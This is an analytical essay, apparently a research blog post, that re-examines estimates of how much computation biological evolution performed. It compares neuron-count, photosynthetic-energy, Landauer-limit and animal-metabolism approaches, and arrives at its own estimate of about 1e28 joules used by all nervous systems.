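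But human neurons aren't typical. They average between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses each, compared with about 25 in *C. elegans*. If the compute needed to simulate a neuron depends mainly on how many synapses it has, a worm's neuron needs far less than a human's. Cotra's figures of 1e4 FLOP/s for a worm and 1e15 for a human are consistent with this, since both come to between 1 and 10 FLOP/s per synapse.

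This matters for the animals Cotra left out, because she compared the smallest nervous systems with some of the largest, and the total also depends on those in between. Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates that land arthropods and fish have between 1e23 and 3.4e23 neurons. If simulating each of those neurons takes as little computation as simulating a worm's, including them would at most roughly double Cotra's total. If each takes as much as a human's, 1e4 FLOP/s, including them would multiply her total by 100 to 350. The true figure is presumably in between, so 1e41 is more likely to underestimate than overestimate the computation needed to simulate all these nervous systems.

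More research on neurons would only partly narrow this down, because the right number depends on what the simulation has to reproduce. Selection acts on what an animal does, so a crude model of its brain would be good enough if it led to the same behaviour. Someone who thinks that learning depends on chemistry inside each part of the neuron will want a more detailed model. Ahuja and Schmidt call the conversion "weird" and doubt that FLOP is a suitable unit for evolution at all.

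An estimate in joules avoids this problem, because a fruit fly needs the same amount of food whether simulating each of its neurons would take 1 FLOP/s or 1e10. The estimate depends instead on the energy that a neuron uses, which biologists can measure.

To convert a FLOP estimate into joules, the estimate and the conversion rate must assume the same FLOP per neuron. The top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3e51 FLOP, assumes 1e10 FLOP/s per neuron, while the conversion rate for human brains, 5e13 FLOP per joule, assumes 1e4. Combining them gives 6e37 joules, about 15,000 times the energy Earth received from sunlight over a billion years (4e33 joules, based on Ahuja and Schmidt's figure of about 4e24 joules a year). If a fly's neuron takes 1e10 FLOP/s to simulate, a human's presumably takes at least as much, so the conversion rate has to rise a millionfold too. When both sides use the same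 FLOP per neuron, it cancels out, and the answer depends only on the number of neurons, the time and the energy per neuron.

### The world around the neurons

Both estimates cover only neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that you can't work out what a neuron will do without knowing what the animal sees and touches, so a simulation of evolution has to include the animal's surroundings. To train AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, its developers had to simulate the board as well as the player.

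How much this adds depends on how detailed the simulated world has to be. At the low end, Sempere suggests Minecraft, a video game with a simple world made of blocks, which needs a computer capable of about 5e11 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running such a computer for the whole of evolution would take 5e27 FLOP, and that running the hardware used for one simulation of Earth's atmosphere would take 4e29 FLOP. Both are negligible next to 1e41 FLOP.

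This comparison is too generous, because a single copy of Minecraft couldn't hold 1e21 worms. Cotra estimates that a worm's nervous system takes only 1e4 FLOP/s to simulate, so simulating the worms' surroundings would take more compute than simulating their neurons if it required more than that per worm. If every worm needed its own Minecraft, the total would be 5e48 FLOP. Elsewhere in her report, Cotra says she expects the environment to take much less compute to run than the AI model being trained. That is plausible for the kind of model she has in mind, which runs at about 1e16 FLOP/s, but much less plausible for a worm.

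Shulman and Bostrom also leave out bodies and surroundings, and they doubt that a realistic world is necessary. Evolution had one without needing to simulate it, but a simpler environment designed to reward abstract reasoning might well produce intelligence more efficiently. Ahuja and Schmidt first tried to estimate how much computation the smallest sufficient world would take. They gave up after about 20 hours, partly because they found no principled way to choose its size or level of detail. They also came to think that the estimate would defeat the purpose of the anchor, because it would be a guess about what could produce intelligence and have little connection to what actually did.

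## Counting the whole living world

A count of every nervous system still leaves out most of the life that shaped animals. Plants evolved poisons, and the animals that ate them evolved ways to detect or tolerate the poisons. Bacteria made our ancestors ill and helped them digest food. Other species shaped each of these in turn, so there is no obvious place to stop counting, and the widest scope includes every living thing.

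Winfield adds that organisms change the conditions other organisms have to adapt to, which biologists call niche construction. In an extreme example, photosynthesis produced the oxygen in the air that large, active animals need to live. He thinks nobody can know what share of the living world was necessary for humans, because each species evolved in surroundings that the others had helped to make.

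Better data might not settle the question either, because it isn't clear what "necessary" means here. If one species of grass had never evolved, another would probably have grown in its place, so you could call each species of grass unnecessary. But if there had been no grass at all, the animals that grazed on it couldn't have survived. The answer depends on whether you imagine removing species one at a time or in groups.

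A total energy budget avoids the need to count animals or guess how many neurons they had. Whatever share of the living world was needed to produce humans, it can't have used more energy than the whole. The result is only an upper limit, though, and most of the energy it includes went to organisms that never had a nervous system, such as trees and phytoplankton.

### What photosynthesis captured

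Winfield's upper bound starts from an estimate that photosynthesis stores about 3,000 EJ a year in living matter. Plants spread across the land during the Devonian period, so he applies this rate to the last 390 million years and gets 1.2e12 EJ. For the roughly three billion years before that, back to the first photosynthesising cyanobacteria, he counts only the sea. Land and sea contribute about equally today, so he assumes 1,500 EJ a year for this earlier period, which adds 4.5e12 EJ.

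The total is 5.7e12 EJ, or 5.7e30 J. That could power about 5e15 training runs the size of Grok 4's and is about seven billion times Winfield's corrected lower bound.

Winfield's annual figure of 3,000 EJ is reasonably close to what a more recent estimate implies. In *How much life existed on Earth*, the earth scientist Peter Crockford estimates that organisms take up about 200 billion tons of carbon a year through primary production. Sugar holds about 39 kJ of energy per gram of carbon, so this comes to 7,800 EJ. Plants, algae and bacteria burn roughly half of what they capture to stay alive, which leaves about 3,900 EJ as net primary production.

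The larger figure includes the energy that plants use for themselves, and using it would roughly double Winfield's total. The net figure is the right one for animals, because it measures all the food available to them.

The rate before land plants is much less certain, and that period accounts for four fifths of Winfield's total. Geologists have traditionally taken carbon isotopes in old rocks as evidence that organic carbon made up a steady share of all carbon burial for 3.8 billion years. In *On Carbon Burial and Net Primary Production Through Earth's History*, Planavsky, Fakhraee and colleagues (2022) note that recent work has begun to question this. They instead estimate past production using a model of how organic carbon breaks down at different oxygen levels.

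*The geologic history of primary productivity* (Crockford et al., 2023) gives an estimate of 1e11 to 1e12 billion tons of carbon for total production over the history of life. The largest uncertainty is in the early Proterozoic, when oxygen first built up in the air. At 39 kJ per gram, the total is 4e30 to 4e31 J. Subtracting half for the organisms' own use leaves 2e30 to 2e31 J, a range that includes Winfield's figure. Even if the ancient seas were a tenth as productive as he assumed, his total would drop only to 1.6e30 J.

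Most of this uncertainty doesn't matter for nervous systems, which appeared only about 600 million years ago. At Winfield's rates, photosynthesis has stored about 1.5e30 J since then. Nearly all animals live on that energy, so they can't have used much more than this, however many there were.

### The Landauer limit

Turning this energy into an amount of computation requires a conversion rate. One option is to take the highest rate that physics allows.

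Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Afterwards, nothing in the cell shows which of the two it held before. The laws of physics don't let the difference vanish, so it passes into the random motion of the surrounding molecules, as heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy this can take:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, a warm day, the Landauer limit is 2.9e-21 joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most 3.5e20 bits.

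Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, which not every computation does. Swapping 0 for 1 and 1 for 0 erases nothing, because you can undo it by swapping again, so in principle it could take no energy. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Landauer's original formula applies to a simple case, while the modern version depends on how the probabilities of a system's possible states change during the computation. The number of erasures in a FLOP also depends on how the machine does its arithmetic.

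### Erdil's bound

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, the AI forecaster Ege Erdil used the Landauer limit to set an upper bound on the computation done by evolution. He gives only an outline there, but Ahuja and Schmidt report the steps from a longer document of his.

Earth absorbs about 4e24 joules of sunlight a year and radiates almost exactly the same amount back into space. Erdil first divides this by the Landauer limit at 3 K, which is roughly the temperature of empty space and so the coldest place to send waste heat. At 3 K an erasure takes only 2.9e-23 joules, so Earth's energy could pay for about 1e47 erasures a year. He then makes four deductions:

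| Reason for the deduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real physical systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit | 4 to 5 |
| Most of Earth's energy doesn't go into evolution | 2 to 3 |
| Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K | 2 |
| Total | 10 to 13 |

This leaves between 1e34 and 1e37 FLOP a year. Erdil uses 1e36, which over a billion years comes to 1e45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's 1e41. The ends of his range would give 1e43 and 1e46.

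The amount of sunlight and the Landauer limit are both well established, but of the four deductions, only the temperature correction follows from physics alone. Without the other three, the ceiling would be about 1e54 erasures. Erdil's 1e45 is therefore a judgement about what is generous enough, and he presents it that way, calling it "sufficiently big to be safe".

His deductions look sensible. Photosynthesis stores 3e21 of the 4e24 joules that arrive each year, a little under a thousandth, so a deduction of three orders of magnitude for unused energy is about right. After the first two deductions, a joule at 300 K is enough for between 3.5e12 and 3.5e14 FLOP. If the human brain does 1e15 FLOP/s, it gets 5e13 FLOP per joule, which is near the middle of that range.

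A commenter on the post disputed the claim that brains are far from the Landauer limit, arguing that it is unfair to compare a whole synaptic signal with a single erased bit because the signal is made up of many simpler operations. The commenter added that most of the energy in any real computer goes into moving signals along wires, which no design can avoid. Erdil replied that the issue makes a difference of about five orders of magnitude, which his 1e45 already includes. This seems right. A ceiling on what brains have done should count all the energy they use, whether it is wasted or unavoidably needed for wiring.

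### Ahuja and Schmidt's revision

Ahuja and Schmidt thought they could get a lower ceiling by using the human brain's efficiency instead of the Landauer limit. They argue that a joule used in a brain surely produces more computation than an average joule of sunlight, about half of which never reaches the ground. Converting all of Earth's energy to computation at the brain's rate should therefore give an overestimate, which can still serve as a ceiling.

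The spreadsheet *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution* divides the energy available by the energy needed for one FLOP, using three different values for the energy per FLOP. The first is the Landauer limit. The second, the caloric approach, divides the energy in a person's daily food by the number of FLOP their brain does in a day. The third does the same calculation with only the energy the brain uses.

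The table gives their results, except for the second and last columns, which aren't theirs. Those two columns use assumed values of 300 K, 97 watts for the body, 20 watts for the brain and 1e15 FLOP/s. The last column shows how much energy would produce each upper bound.

| Method | Joules per FLOP | Upper bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Lower bound (FLOP) | Energy implied by the upper bound |
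|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 2.9e-21 | 6.2e46 | 6.2e41 | 6.2e35 | 1.8e26 J |
| Whole body (caloric) | 9.7e-14 | 1.7e40 | 1.8e37 | 1.8e35 | 1.6e27 J |
| Brain only | 2e-14 | 6.1e40 | 8.7e37 | 1.7e36 | 1.2e27 J |

Both new upper bounds, about 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP, are lower than Cotra's 1e41. Ahuja and Schmidt conclude that someone who trusts this method might replace her figure with roughly 2e40.

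The energy column points to an error. Ahuja and Schmidt say they are converting the energy Earth absorbed over a billion years, which is 4e33 J, but the brain row implies only 1.2e27 J, about three million times less. That is also nearly 5,000 times less than Winfield's 5.7e30 J, although the sunlight figure should be much larger than his because photosynthesis captures only a tiny fraction of sunlight.

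The missing factor is almost certainly in the energy, because neither the difference in time span nor the brain's efficiency can explain it. Winfield covers about 3.4 billion years instead of one billion, but photosynthesis in the last 600 million years alone stored over a thousand times more energy than the brain row implies. For 4e33 J to produce only 6e40 FLOP, a human brain would have to do about 3e8 FLOP/s, which is 30,000 times below the bottom of Carlsmith's main range.

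My best guess is that a conversion from years to seconds is missing, which would fit unusually well.

Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1.7e17 watts. Multiplying that by a billion years, without converting the years to seconds, gives 1.7e26, almost exactly the energy that the Landauer row implies. The other two rows then fit if the brain does 7e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range. This mistake would make all three upper bounds too low by a factor of 3.2e7, the number of seconds in a year. Neither the text nor the spreadsheet's description of the methods confirms it.

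Redoing the calculation with 4e33 J gives 2e47 FLOP at the brain's rate and 4e46 at the body's. Both are higher than Erdil's 1e45, so changing the method doesn't lower the ceiling. Erdil's deductions had already brought his conversion rate close to the brain's, and he also allowed for the sunlight that life never uses.

Applying the same conversion rates to food instead of sunlight gives a better upper bound. Photosynthesis has stored 1.5e30 J since the first neurons evolved, enough for about 7e43 FLOP at the brain's rate or 1.5e43 at the body's. Both totals are lower than Erdil's figure but still a few hundred times higher than Cotra's, so they give no reason to reduce her estimate.

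### Whether it is still an upper bound

A ceiling based on the brain's efficiency is weaker than one based on the Landauer limit, because it relies on an estimate of how much computation the brain does. If matching a brain takes 1e17 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, the ceiling rises from 7e43 to 7e45. If it takes 1e13, the ceiling falls to 7e41. The ceiling also holds only if other animals' neurons don't do much more computation per joule than ours.

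With those caveats, it is a reasonable upper limit on the energy used by nervous systems. Microbes and fungi consume most of the food that photosynthesis produces, and animals use most of their share for things other than neurons, so counting all of it as fuel for human brains is a large overestimate.

The brain's rate of computation per joule doesn't set a maximum for the whole living world if computation includes what happens inside cells. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017) treats growth, reproduction and evolution as processes that require computation, and cells are much closer to the Landauer limit than brains are. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes from DNA into RNA, uses about 4e-20 joules for each letter it adds, roughly ten times the minimum energy needed to erase the one or two bits in a letter. If cells had used just 1% of the 1.5e30 J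 on steps like this, they would have carried out about 4e47 of them, though a copied letter isn't equivalent to a FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt recognize this difficulty. They are unsure where information processing ends, and wonder whether the decay of dead matter, the extinction of a species or the loss of a gene from a population should count. They think the energy method covers all neural activity plus a large surplus.

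The ceiling also no longer holds if the aim is to simulate life in fine detail. A blogger called Meandering Moose, whose estimate Ahuja and Schmidt review, argues that a true upper bound should simulate every atom. The calculation multiplies 1e10 people by 1e28 atoms each, then by a million to include other organisms and their surroundings. At one FLOP per atom per second for 1e16 seconds, the total is 1e60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt object that the factor of a million is arbitrary and that one FLOP per atom per second is almost certainly too low.

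Dividing 1e60 FLOP by the energy in a billion years of sunlight gives 2.5e26 FLOP per joule, about 700,000 times the number of bit erasures per joule that the Landauer limit allows at 300 K. This doesn't break any law of physics, because atoms move without erasing a bit for every FLOP a computer would need to predict their motion. The energy a natural process uses therefore doesn't limit how much computation it would take to simulate it.

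### Kurian's speed limit

Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, also arrives at 1e60, but for the operations that all eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi) could have performed since Earth formed. His limit is on speed rather than energy use.

It is based on the Margolus-Levitin theorem, which sets a minimum time for a physical system to change into a clearly different state. The more energy the system holds, the shorter this minimum is. A system can hold energy without using it up, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how much food an organism would need to run at a given speed.

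Kurian applies this idea to the protein fibres that act as a cell's skeleton. His group found signs that molecules in these fibres can share a single particle of ultraviolet light and give it off faster than any of them could alone. From this he derives a maximum of 1e13 operations per second for a bundle of fibres, about 1% of what the theorem allows.

Eukaryotes contain about 465 billion tons of carbon, which makes 4.7e26 cells at a billionth of a gram per cell. Kurian assumes 100 bundles per cell, for a total of about 5e41 operations per second, which he rounds down to 1e41. Over the 1.4e17 seconds Earth has existed, the unrounded rate comes to 7e58 operations, so the 1e60 he printed is about 15 times too high for his inputs.

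He also assumes that the mass of eukaryotes has never changed. Land plants make up most of that mass today, and McMahon and Parnell's *The Deep History of Earth's Biomass* describes the mass of life at the surface as relatively low until about 400 million years ago. Allowing for this would lower the total by roughly another factor of ten.

Neither correction matters as much as whether cells compute this way at all. The experiments measured how the fibres respond to ultraviolet light, but they did not show that cells use the fibres to process information. Kurian also calculates that a human brain running at the limit would have to get rid of up to 1e5 watts, about 5,000 times the power it actually uses and far more than a body could sustain.

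Kurian estimates that the neurons of all animals together perform about 1e25 operations per second, at 1,000 per neuron. This happens to equal the rate Cotra gives for worms, so over her 1e16 seconds it gives the same total of 1e41 operations. Kurian's inputs for all eukaryotes give a total about seventeen orders of magnitude higher. Roughly twelve of those orders come from the speed he assigns to each cell, four from counting all cells instead of only neurons, and one from measuring time from Earth's formation.

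## How much energy nervous systems have used

The 1.5e30 J that photosynthesis has stored since the first neurons appeared is only a ceiling, and nervous systems must have used far less. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the actual amount in joules. The nearest thing is the total of 1e32 to 7e32 neuron-years from Eukaryote Writes Blog, which says nothing about energy until you know how much a neuron uses. The estimate below is therefore a new one. Its inputs mostly come from published measurements, but no biologist has reviewed the way it combines them. The formula is:

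energy = animals' metabolic power × nervous system's share × duration

Animals' metabolic power is the rate at which all animals alive at one time use energy, averaged over the whole period. The share is the fraction of that energy used by nervous tissue, and the duration is the time since the first neurons. Estimating these quantities doesn't require counting neurons or converting anything to FLOP. Multiplying the number of neurons by the energy each one uses gives a second estimate as a check on the first.

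### When neurons appeared

Nerves hardly ever fossilise, so their origin has to be dated from indirect evidence. Insects and vertebrates both have neurons, and the simplest explanation is that their last common ancestor had them too. Winfield dates that ancestor to about 570 million years ago. Genetic estimates for the origin of animals are often between 650 and 800 million years ago, though few fossils support such early dates. Cotra's 600 million years, or 1.9e16 seconds, is a reasonable middle value.

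Biologists also disagree about whether neurons evolved once or twice. Sponges and *Trichoplax*, a tiny flat sea animal, have no neurons. Comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of hairs, do have them. According to some genetic studies, comb jellies split off from all other animals before sponges did. If so, either the first animals had neurons and sponges lost them, or neurons evolved separately in comb jellies and in the ancestors of the other animals that have them.

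Supporters of two origins point out that comb jellies lack several of the chemical signals that other animals' neurons use. Opponents reply that animals often lose complex organs, and that sponges have many of the genes that other animals use to build synapses. Other genetic studies find that sponges split off first, which removes much of the reason to propose a second origin.

The dispute barely affects the energy total, which includes every neuron regardless of ancestry. The start date also matters little. Starting 540 million years ago, when many animal groups appeared within a short time, would lower the total by 10%. Starting 800 million years ago would raise it by a third, but only if the earliest animals used as much energy as today's, which is very unlikely.

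### How much energy animals use today

Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues (2023), in *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components*, estimate that organisms that live on the products of photosynthesis but don't photosynthesise themselves use about 110 terawatts (1 TW = 1e12 watts). Of this, 57 TW is in open water, 50 TW in soils and 3 TW in the sea floor. Winfield's figure of 3,000 EJ a year, or 95 TW, is close to this total. The 110 TW includes the energy used by bacteria and fungi, so it is an upper limit for animals.

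One way to estimate the animals' part is to multiply their mass by the rate at which a gram of animal uses energy. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that all animals contain about 2 billion tons of carbon, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. (The paper measures carbon because animals' water content varies so much. A living animal weighs very roughly ten times as much as its carbon.) Marine arthropods, mostly small crustaceans, make up half of the total, and fish make up another third.

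Hoehler and colleagues compiled more than 10,000 measurements of metabolic rate from over 2,900 species, most of them animals. The average for an organism at rest is 0.012 watts per gram of carbon, and about two thirds of the measurements are within a factor of five of this. Animals contain about two billion tons (2e15 grams) of carbon, so at this rate they use about 2e15 × 0.012 = 2.4e13 W, or 24 TW.

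This average comes mainly from mammals, birds, insects and fish that are easy to keep in a laboratory, but most of the world's animal mass is in the sea. Estimating each group separately is safer.

The largest group is zooplankton, the animals that drift in the water. Hernández-León and Ikeda (2005), in *A global assessment of mesozooplankton respiration in the ocean*, combined measurements from all latitudes and concluded that mid-sized zooplankton breathe out 13 billion tons of carbon a year, four fifths of it in the top 200 metres. By a rule of thumb from Hoehler and colleagues, an organism that breathes out 1 kg of carbon a year is using about 1 watt. The zooplankton therefore use about 13 TW. (The previous section's figure of 39 kJ per gram of carbon would give 16 TW.)

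Hernández-León and Ikeda's figure is three to eight times higher than other researchers' figures at the time, but later work makes it more believable. *Large deep-sea zooplankton biomass mirrors primary production in the global ocean* estimates that zooplankton contain 1.4 billion tons of carbon, two thirds of it more than 200 metres down, where earlier surveys had found much less. Dividing 13 TW by that mass of carbon gives 0.009 watts per gram, which is close to the average across species.

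*The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales* estimates how much energy fish use by fitting curves to measurements from about a hundred species, adjusted to 15°C. A fish uses about 2.7e-4 watts per gram of body weight at rest and 1.2e-3 at full effort. The paper takes the geometric mean, 5.7e-4 watts per gram, as a possible figure for normal activity. This is probably a little high, because most fish live between 200 and 1,000 metres down, where the water is usually colder than 15°C.

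| Group | Carbon (billion tons) | Watts per gram of carbon | Power (TW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zooplankton, mostly marine arthropods | 1 to 1.4 | from measured respiration | 13 |
| Fish | 0.7 | 0.0057 | 4 |
| Land arthropods | 0.2 | 0.012 | 2.4 |
| Earthworms and other segmented worms | 0.2 | 0.012 | 2.4 |
| Molluscs | 0.2 | 0.012 | 2.4 |
| Jellyfish, corals and relatives | 0.1 | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| Nematodes | 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.5 |
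| Wild mammals and birds | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.4 |
| Total | about 2.5 | | about 26 |

(The rate for nematodes is higher because smaller organisms tend to use slightly more energy per gram. The rate for mammals and birds is the one Hoehler and colleagues calculate for livestock.)

A sensible round number is 20 TW, a little below the total, because corals and mussels probably use less energy than the average species and the zooplankton figure is at the high end of published estimates.

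The low estimate uses the smallest of the zooplankton figures that Hernández-León and Ikeda were correcting, about 1.6 TW. It assumes that fish are always at rest and that everything else uses a fifth as much as in the table, which gives a total of about 5 TW. The high estimate uses the top of the zooplankton range, assumes that fish are always at full effort, and doubles the rest. This gives about 45 TW, or 50 in round numbers, which is nearly half of the 110 TW available. Animals probably could not use much more than that, because microbes break down most of the dead plant matter on land.

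The table leaves out people, who use 1.07 TW, and livestock, which use 3.9 TW. Together they use about a quarter as much as all wild animals, but they have done so for far too short a time to affect the total.

### Animals in the past

The formula uses an average over 600 million years, and the present may not be typical. The average food supply seems to have been only modestly smaller than today's. At Winfield's rates, photosynthesis stored an average of 78 TW over the period, compared with 95 TW now. The average is lower because photosynthesis stored less energy before plants spread across the land.

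It is much less clear how much of the food animals were eating. Eukaryote Writes Blog looked for dates when the main groups became common. Insects appeared about 470 million years ago, around the time plants colonised the land, but they didn't diversify much until some could fly, about 324 million years ago. The first fish lived about 500 million years ago. A wide range of predatory fish appeared only around 360 million years ago, which the blog takes as a sign that there were plenty of smaller fish to eat by then.

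If animals reached their present level of energy use 470 million years ago and used almost nothing before that, the average over 600 million years is 78% of today's level. If they reached it 360 million years ago, the average is 60%. If they reached it only 200 million years ago, for example because the ancient oceans had far less zooplankton, the average is a third.

Animals may also have used more energy in some past periods than they do today. Eukaryote Writes Blog's higher total, which follows a reconstruction of the combined mass of plants and animals, implies an average of 1.3e24 neurons alive at a time over the past 540 million years. That is slightly above its main range for today, 1e23 to 1e24, but plants make up nearly all of the mass in the reconstruction.

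Humans have not changed today's figure much. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of wild land mammals has fallen by about six sevenths since before the extinctions of the last 50,000 years, and that of marine mammals by about four fifths. But all wild mammals together contained only about 0.04 billion tons of carbon before these losses. Fish have lost about 0.1 billion tons out of around 0.8, mostly from species that people catch.

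It seems reasonable to assume that animals used an average of 15 TW, three quarters of today's level, with a range from 0.3 times today's level to the same as today. That comes to about 15e12 W × 1.9e16 s = 2.9e29 J over the whole period, a fifth of the energy that photosynthesis stored.

### The nervous system's share

The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, an unusually large share for a vertebrate. Mink, Blumenschine and Adams (1981) compared 42 species of fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and found that most vertebrates use 2 to 8% of their resting energy for the brain and spinal cord. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, gives 2 to 10% for the brains of vertebrates other than humans.

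The share probably varies so little among mammals because the brain's energy use and the body's grow at similar rates. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that a mammal's brain uses energy in proportion to its volume raised to the power 0.86. Brain volume grows roughly as body mass to the power 0.75, so the brain's energy use grows as body mass to the power 0.75 × 0.86 ≈ 0.65. The whole body's energy use grows as body mass to a power between 2/3 and 3/4. If one mammal is a thousand times heavier than another, its brain's share of the body's energy use is one-seventh to one-half smaller.

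These percentages apply to animals at rest. A fish swimming about uses roughly twice as much energy as a resting one, and most of the extra goes to its muscles, so a share of 2 to 8% at rest becomes 1 to 4% in normal life.

Vertebrates account for only about a sixth of the energy in the table above, and the same percentages may not apply to copepods, insects and worms. Small animals tend to have large brains for their size, which would raise the share. In the nematode *C. elegans*, 302 of the adult's 959 body cells are neurons, though these are small and take up much less than a third of the animal. On the other hand, corals and mussels have very little nervous tissue.

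Synapse counts give an independent check for nematodes. According to Herculano-Houzel, signalling across synapses accounts for 80 to 90% of the energy used in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. Dividing the human brain's 20 watts among its 1e14 to 1e15 synapses gives 2e-14 to 2e-13 watts per synapse. At this rate, the 7,500 synapses of a *C. elegans* would use 1.5e-10 to 1.5e-9 watts. An average soil nematode uses about 1.6e-9 watts in total (calculated below), so its nervous system would use 9% to 94% of its energy.

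The upper end is far too high, since the worm also needs energy to move and lay eggs. A human brain is more than 20 degrees warmer than most soil, and that much cooling usually slows chemical reactions by a factor of about five. Adjusting for this lowers the share to between 2% and 19%. The calculation is crude, because most of a worm's synapses work differently from ours, but it suggests that a worm's share isn't wildly different from a vertebrate's.

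A range of 1 to 10% covers most of these possibilities. The estimate uses 4%.

### The estimate

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals' average power | 1.5 TW | 15 TW | 50 TW |
| Nervous system's share | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Duration | 1.9e16 s | 1.9e16 s | 1.9e16 s |
| Energy used by nervous systems | 3e26 J | 1e28 J | 1e29 J |

In the low and high columns, every input is at the same end of its range, so the true figure is more likely to be near the middle than at either end. A total of 1e28 J is about 0.7% of the energy that photosynthesis stored over the same period.

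All the nervous systems in the world have together used energy at an average rate of about 0.6 TW. By comparison, the brains of the eight billion people alive today use 0.16 TW, and Hoehler and colleagues put humanity's use of energy for technology at 18.5 TW, about 30 times the average for all nervous systems.

The energy estimate converts to 5e41 FLOP at the human brain's rate of 5e13 FLOP per joule, five times Cotra's figure. The range is 1.5e40 to 5e42 FLOP, not counting uncertainty about the conversion rate, which spans another four orders of magnitude.

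### What a neuron uses

The second method starts from the energy used by a single neuron. Herculano-Houzel divided the brain's measured glucose use by its number of neurons in six species: mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human. She had expected the larger neurons of some species to use more energy. Instead, the result varied by a factor of only 1.4, even though the number of neurons varied by a factor of over 1,200. The average is 5.8e-9 micromoles of glucose a minute. A mole of glucose releases about 2.8 million joules, so this is 2.7e-10 watts per neuron. (This includes the energy used by the cells that support each neuron.)

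Dividing the human brain's 20 watts by its 86 billion neurons gives a similar figure, 2.3e-10 watts per neuron. This is an average, and a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses about 17 times as much power as one in the cerebellum, where most of the brain's neurons are.

This figure can't hold for all animals. The 1e25 neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's deliberately generous count would need 1e25 × 2.3e-10 = 2.3e15 W for neurons alone, which is 24 times what photosynthesis stores. Even the lower count of 1e23 to 1e24 neurons from Eukaryote Writes Blog would require 23 to 230 TW, while all wild animals together probably use about 20 TW.

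An overestimate of the neuron count could explain part of this, but the same problem appears in individual animals. A small fish such as a zebrafish weighs about a third of a gram and has roughly 5 million neurons. At the human rate per neuron, those neurons would use 1.2 milliwatts, while the whole fish uses about 0.18 milliwatts.

For smaller animals, Hoehler and colleagues' measurements give a formula for an organism's resting power:

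power in watts = 0.0104 × (grams of carbon)^0.95

A fruit fly weighs about a milligram, about a tenth of it carbon. The formula gives 0.0104 × (1e-4)^0.95 = 1.7e-6 watts, not far from the 1.1e-6 watts that Winfield gives for an organism of that weight. The fly's 100,000 neurons would need 2.3e-5 watts at the human rate per neuron.

| Animal | Neurons | Power if each neuron used as much as a human's (W) | Power of the whole animal (W) | Watts per neuron at a 4% share |
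|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8.6e10 | 20 | 97 | 2.3e-10 (measured, 20% share) |
| Small fish | 5e6 | 1.2e-3 | 1.8e-4 | 1.4e-12 |
| Fruit fly | 1e5 | 2.3e-5 | 1.7e-6 | 7e-13 |
| Average soil nematode | 302 | 7e-8 | 1.6e-9 | 2e-13 |

If each neuron used as much energy as a human neuron, the fish's nervous system would use 6 times as much energy as the whole animal, the fly's 14 times as much and the worm's over 40 times as much. Individual species can differ a lot from Hoehler and colleagues' formula, but even a fly that used ten times as much energy as the formula gives couldn't power 100,000 neurons at the human rate.

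Neurons in small animals must therefore use much less energy than ours. This makes sense if neurons use energy mainly at their synapses, because a human neuron has far more of them than a worm's. Most small animals are also colder than mammals. Herculano-Houzel found her constant figure in rodents and primates, and her data give no reason to extend it to insects or worms.

### Adding up the neurons

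The last column of the table can now go with the numbers of neurons from the earlier section:

- Nematodes have about 3e23 neurons (if there are 1e21 worms), which use 0.06 TW.
- Land arthropods have 6e22 to 2e23 neurons, which use 0.04 to 0.13 TW.
- Fish have 4e22 to 1.4e23 neurons, which use 0.06 to 0.2 TW.

The total is between 0.16 and 0.4 TW, compared with 0.8 TW from taking 4% of 20 TW. At three quarters of today's level for 600 million years, it comes to between 2e27 and 6e27 J. This is a fifth to a half of the first estimate but well within its range. The comparison tests whether the neuron counts fit the amount of energy that animals use, but it isn't fully independent, because the energy per neuron already assumes a 4% share.

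Most of the gap comes from zooplankton, which account for half of the energy wild animals use but less than 1% of the neurons in Eukaryote Writes Blog's count. The post estimates that about 8e18 copepods and similar animals have 1.6e21 neurons between them. If they use 13 TW, each uses about 1.6e-6 watts, almost exactly as much as a fruit fly. Yet a fruit fly has 100,000 neurons, while the post's figure for a typical adult copepod is only 728.

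These figures don't fit together well. The 728 neurons are a guess, scaled up from a single report of 400 in a copepod larva, and may be much too low. There may also be many more copepods than the post estimates, since dividing 1.4 billion tons of carbon among 8e18 animals gives each one 0.17 milligrams, a lot for an animal about a millimetre long. Or zooplankton may spend less than 4% of their energy on nerves. If they spent almost nothing on them, the first estimate would fall by half. Counting the neurons of a few common copepods would resolve much of this uncertainty.

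The remaining gap comes from earthworms, snails and jellyfish, which have no row of their own in the neuron count.

### Whether the worms could have existed

Estimating how much energy a nematode uses helps check whether the world could feed the 1e21 nematodes that the evolution anchor assumes. *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues) estimates that topsoil holds 4.4e20 nematodes with a total mass of about 0.3 billion tons. An average worm therefore weighs 0.7 millionths of a gram. If a tenth of that is carbon, the worm uses 1.6e-9 watts according to Hoehler and colleagues' formula.

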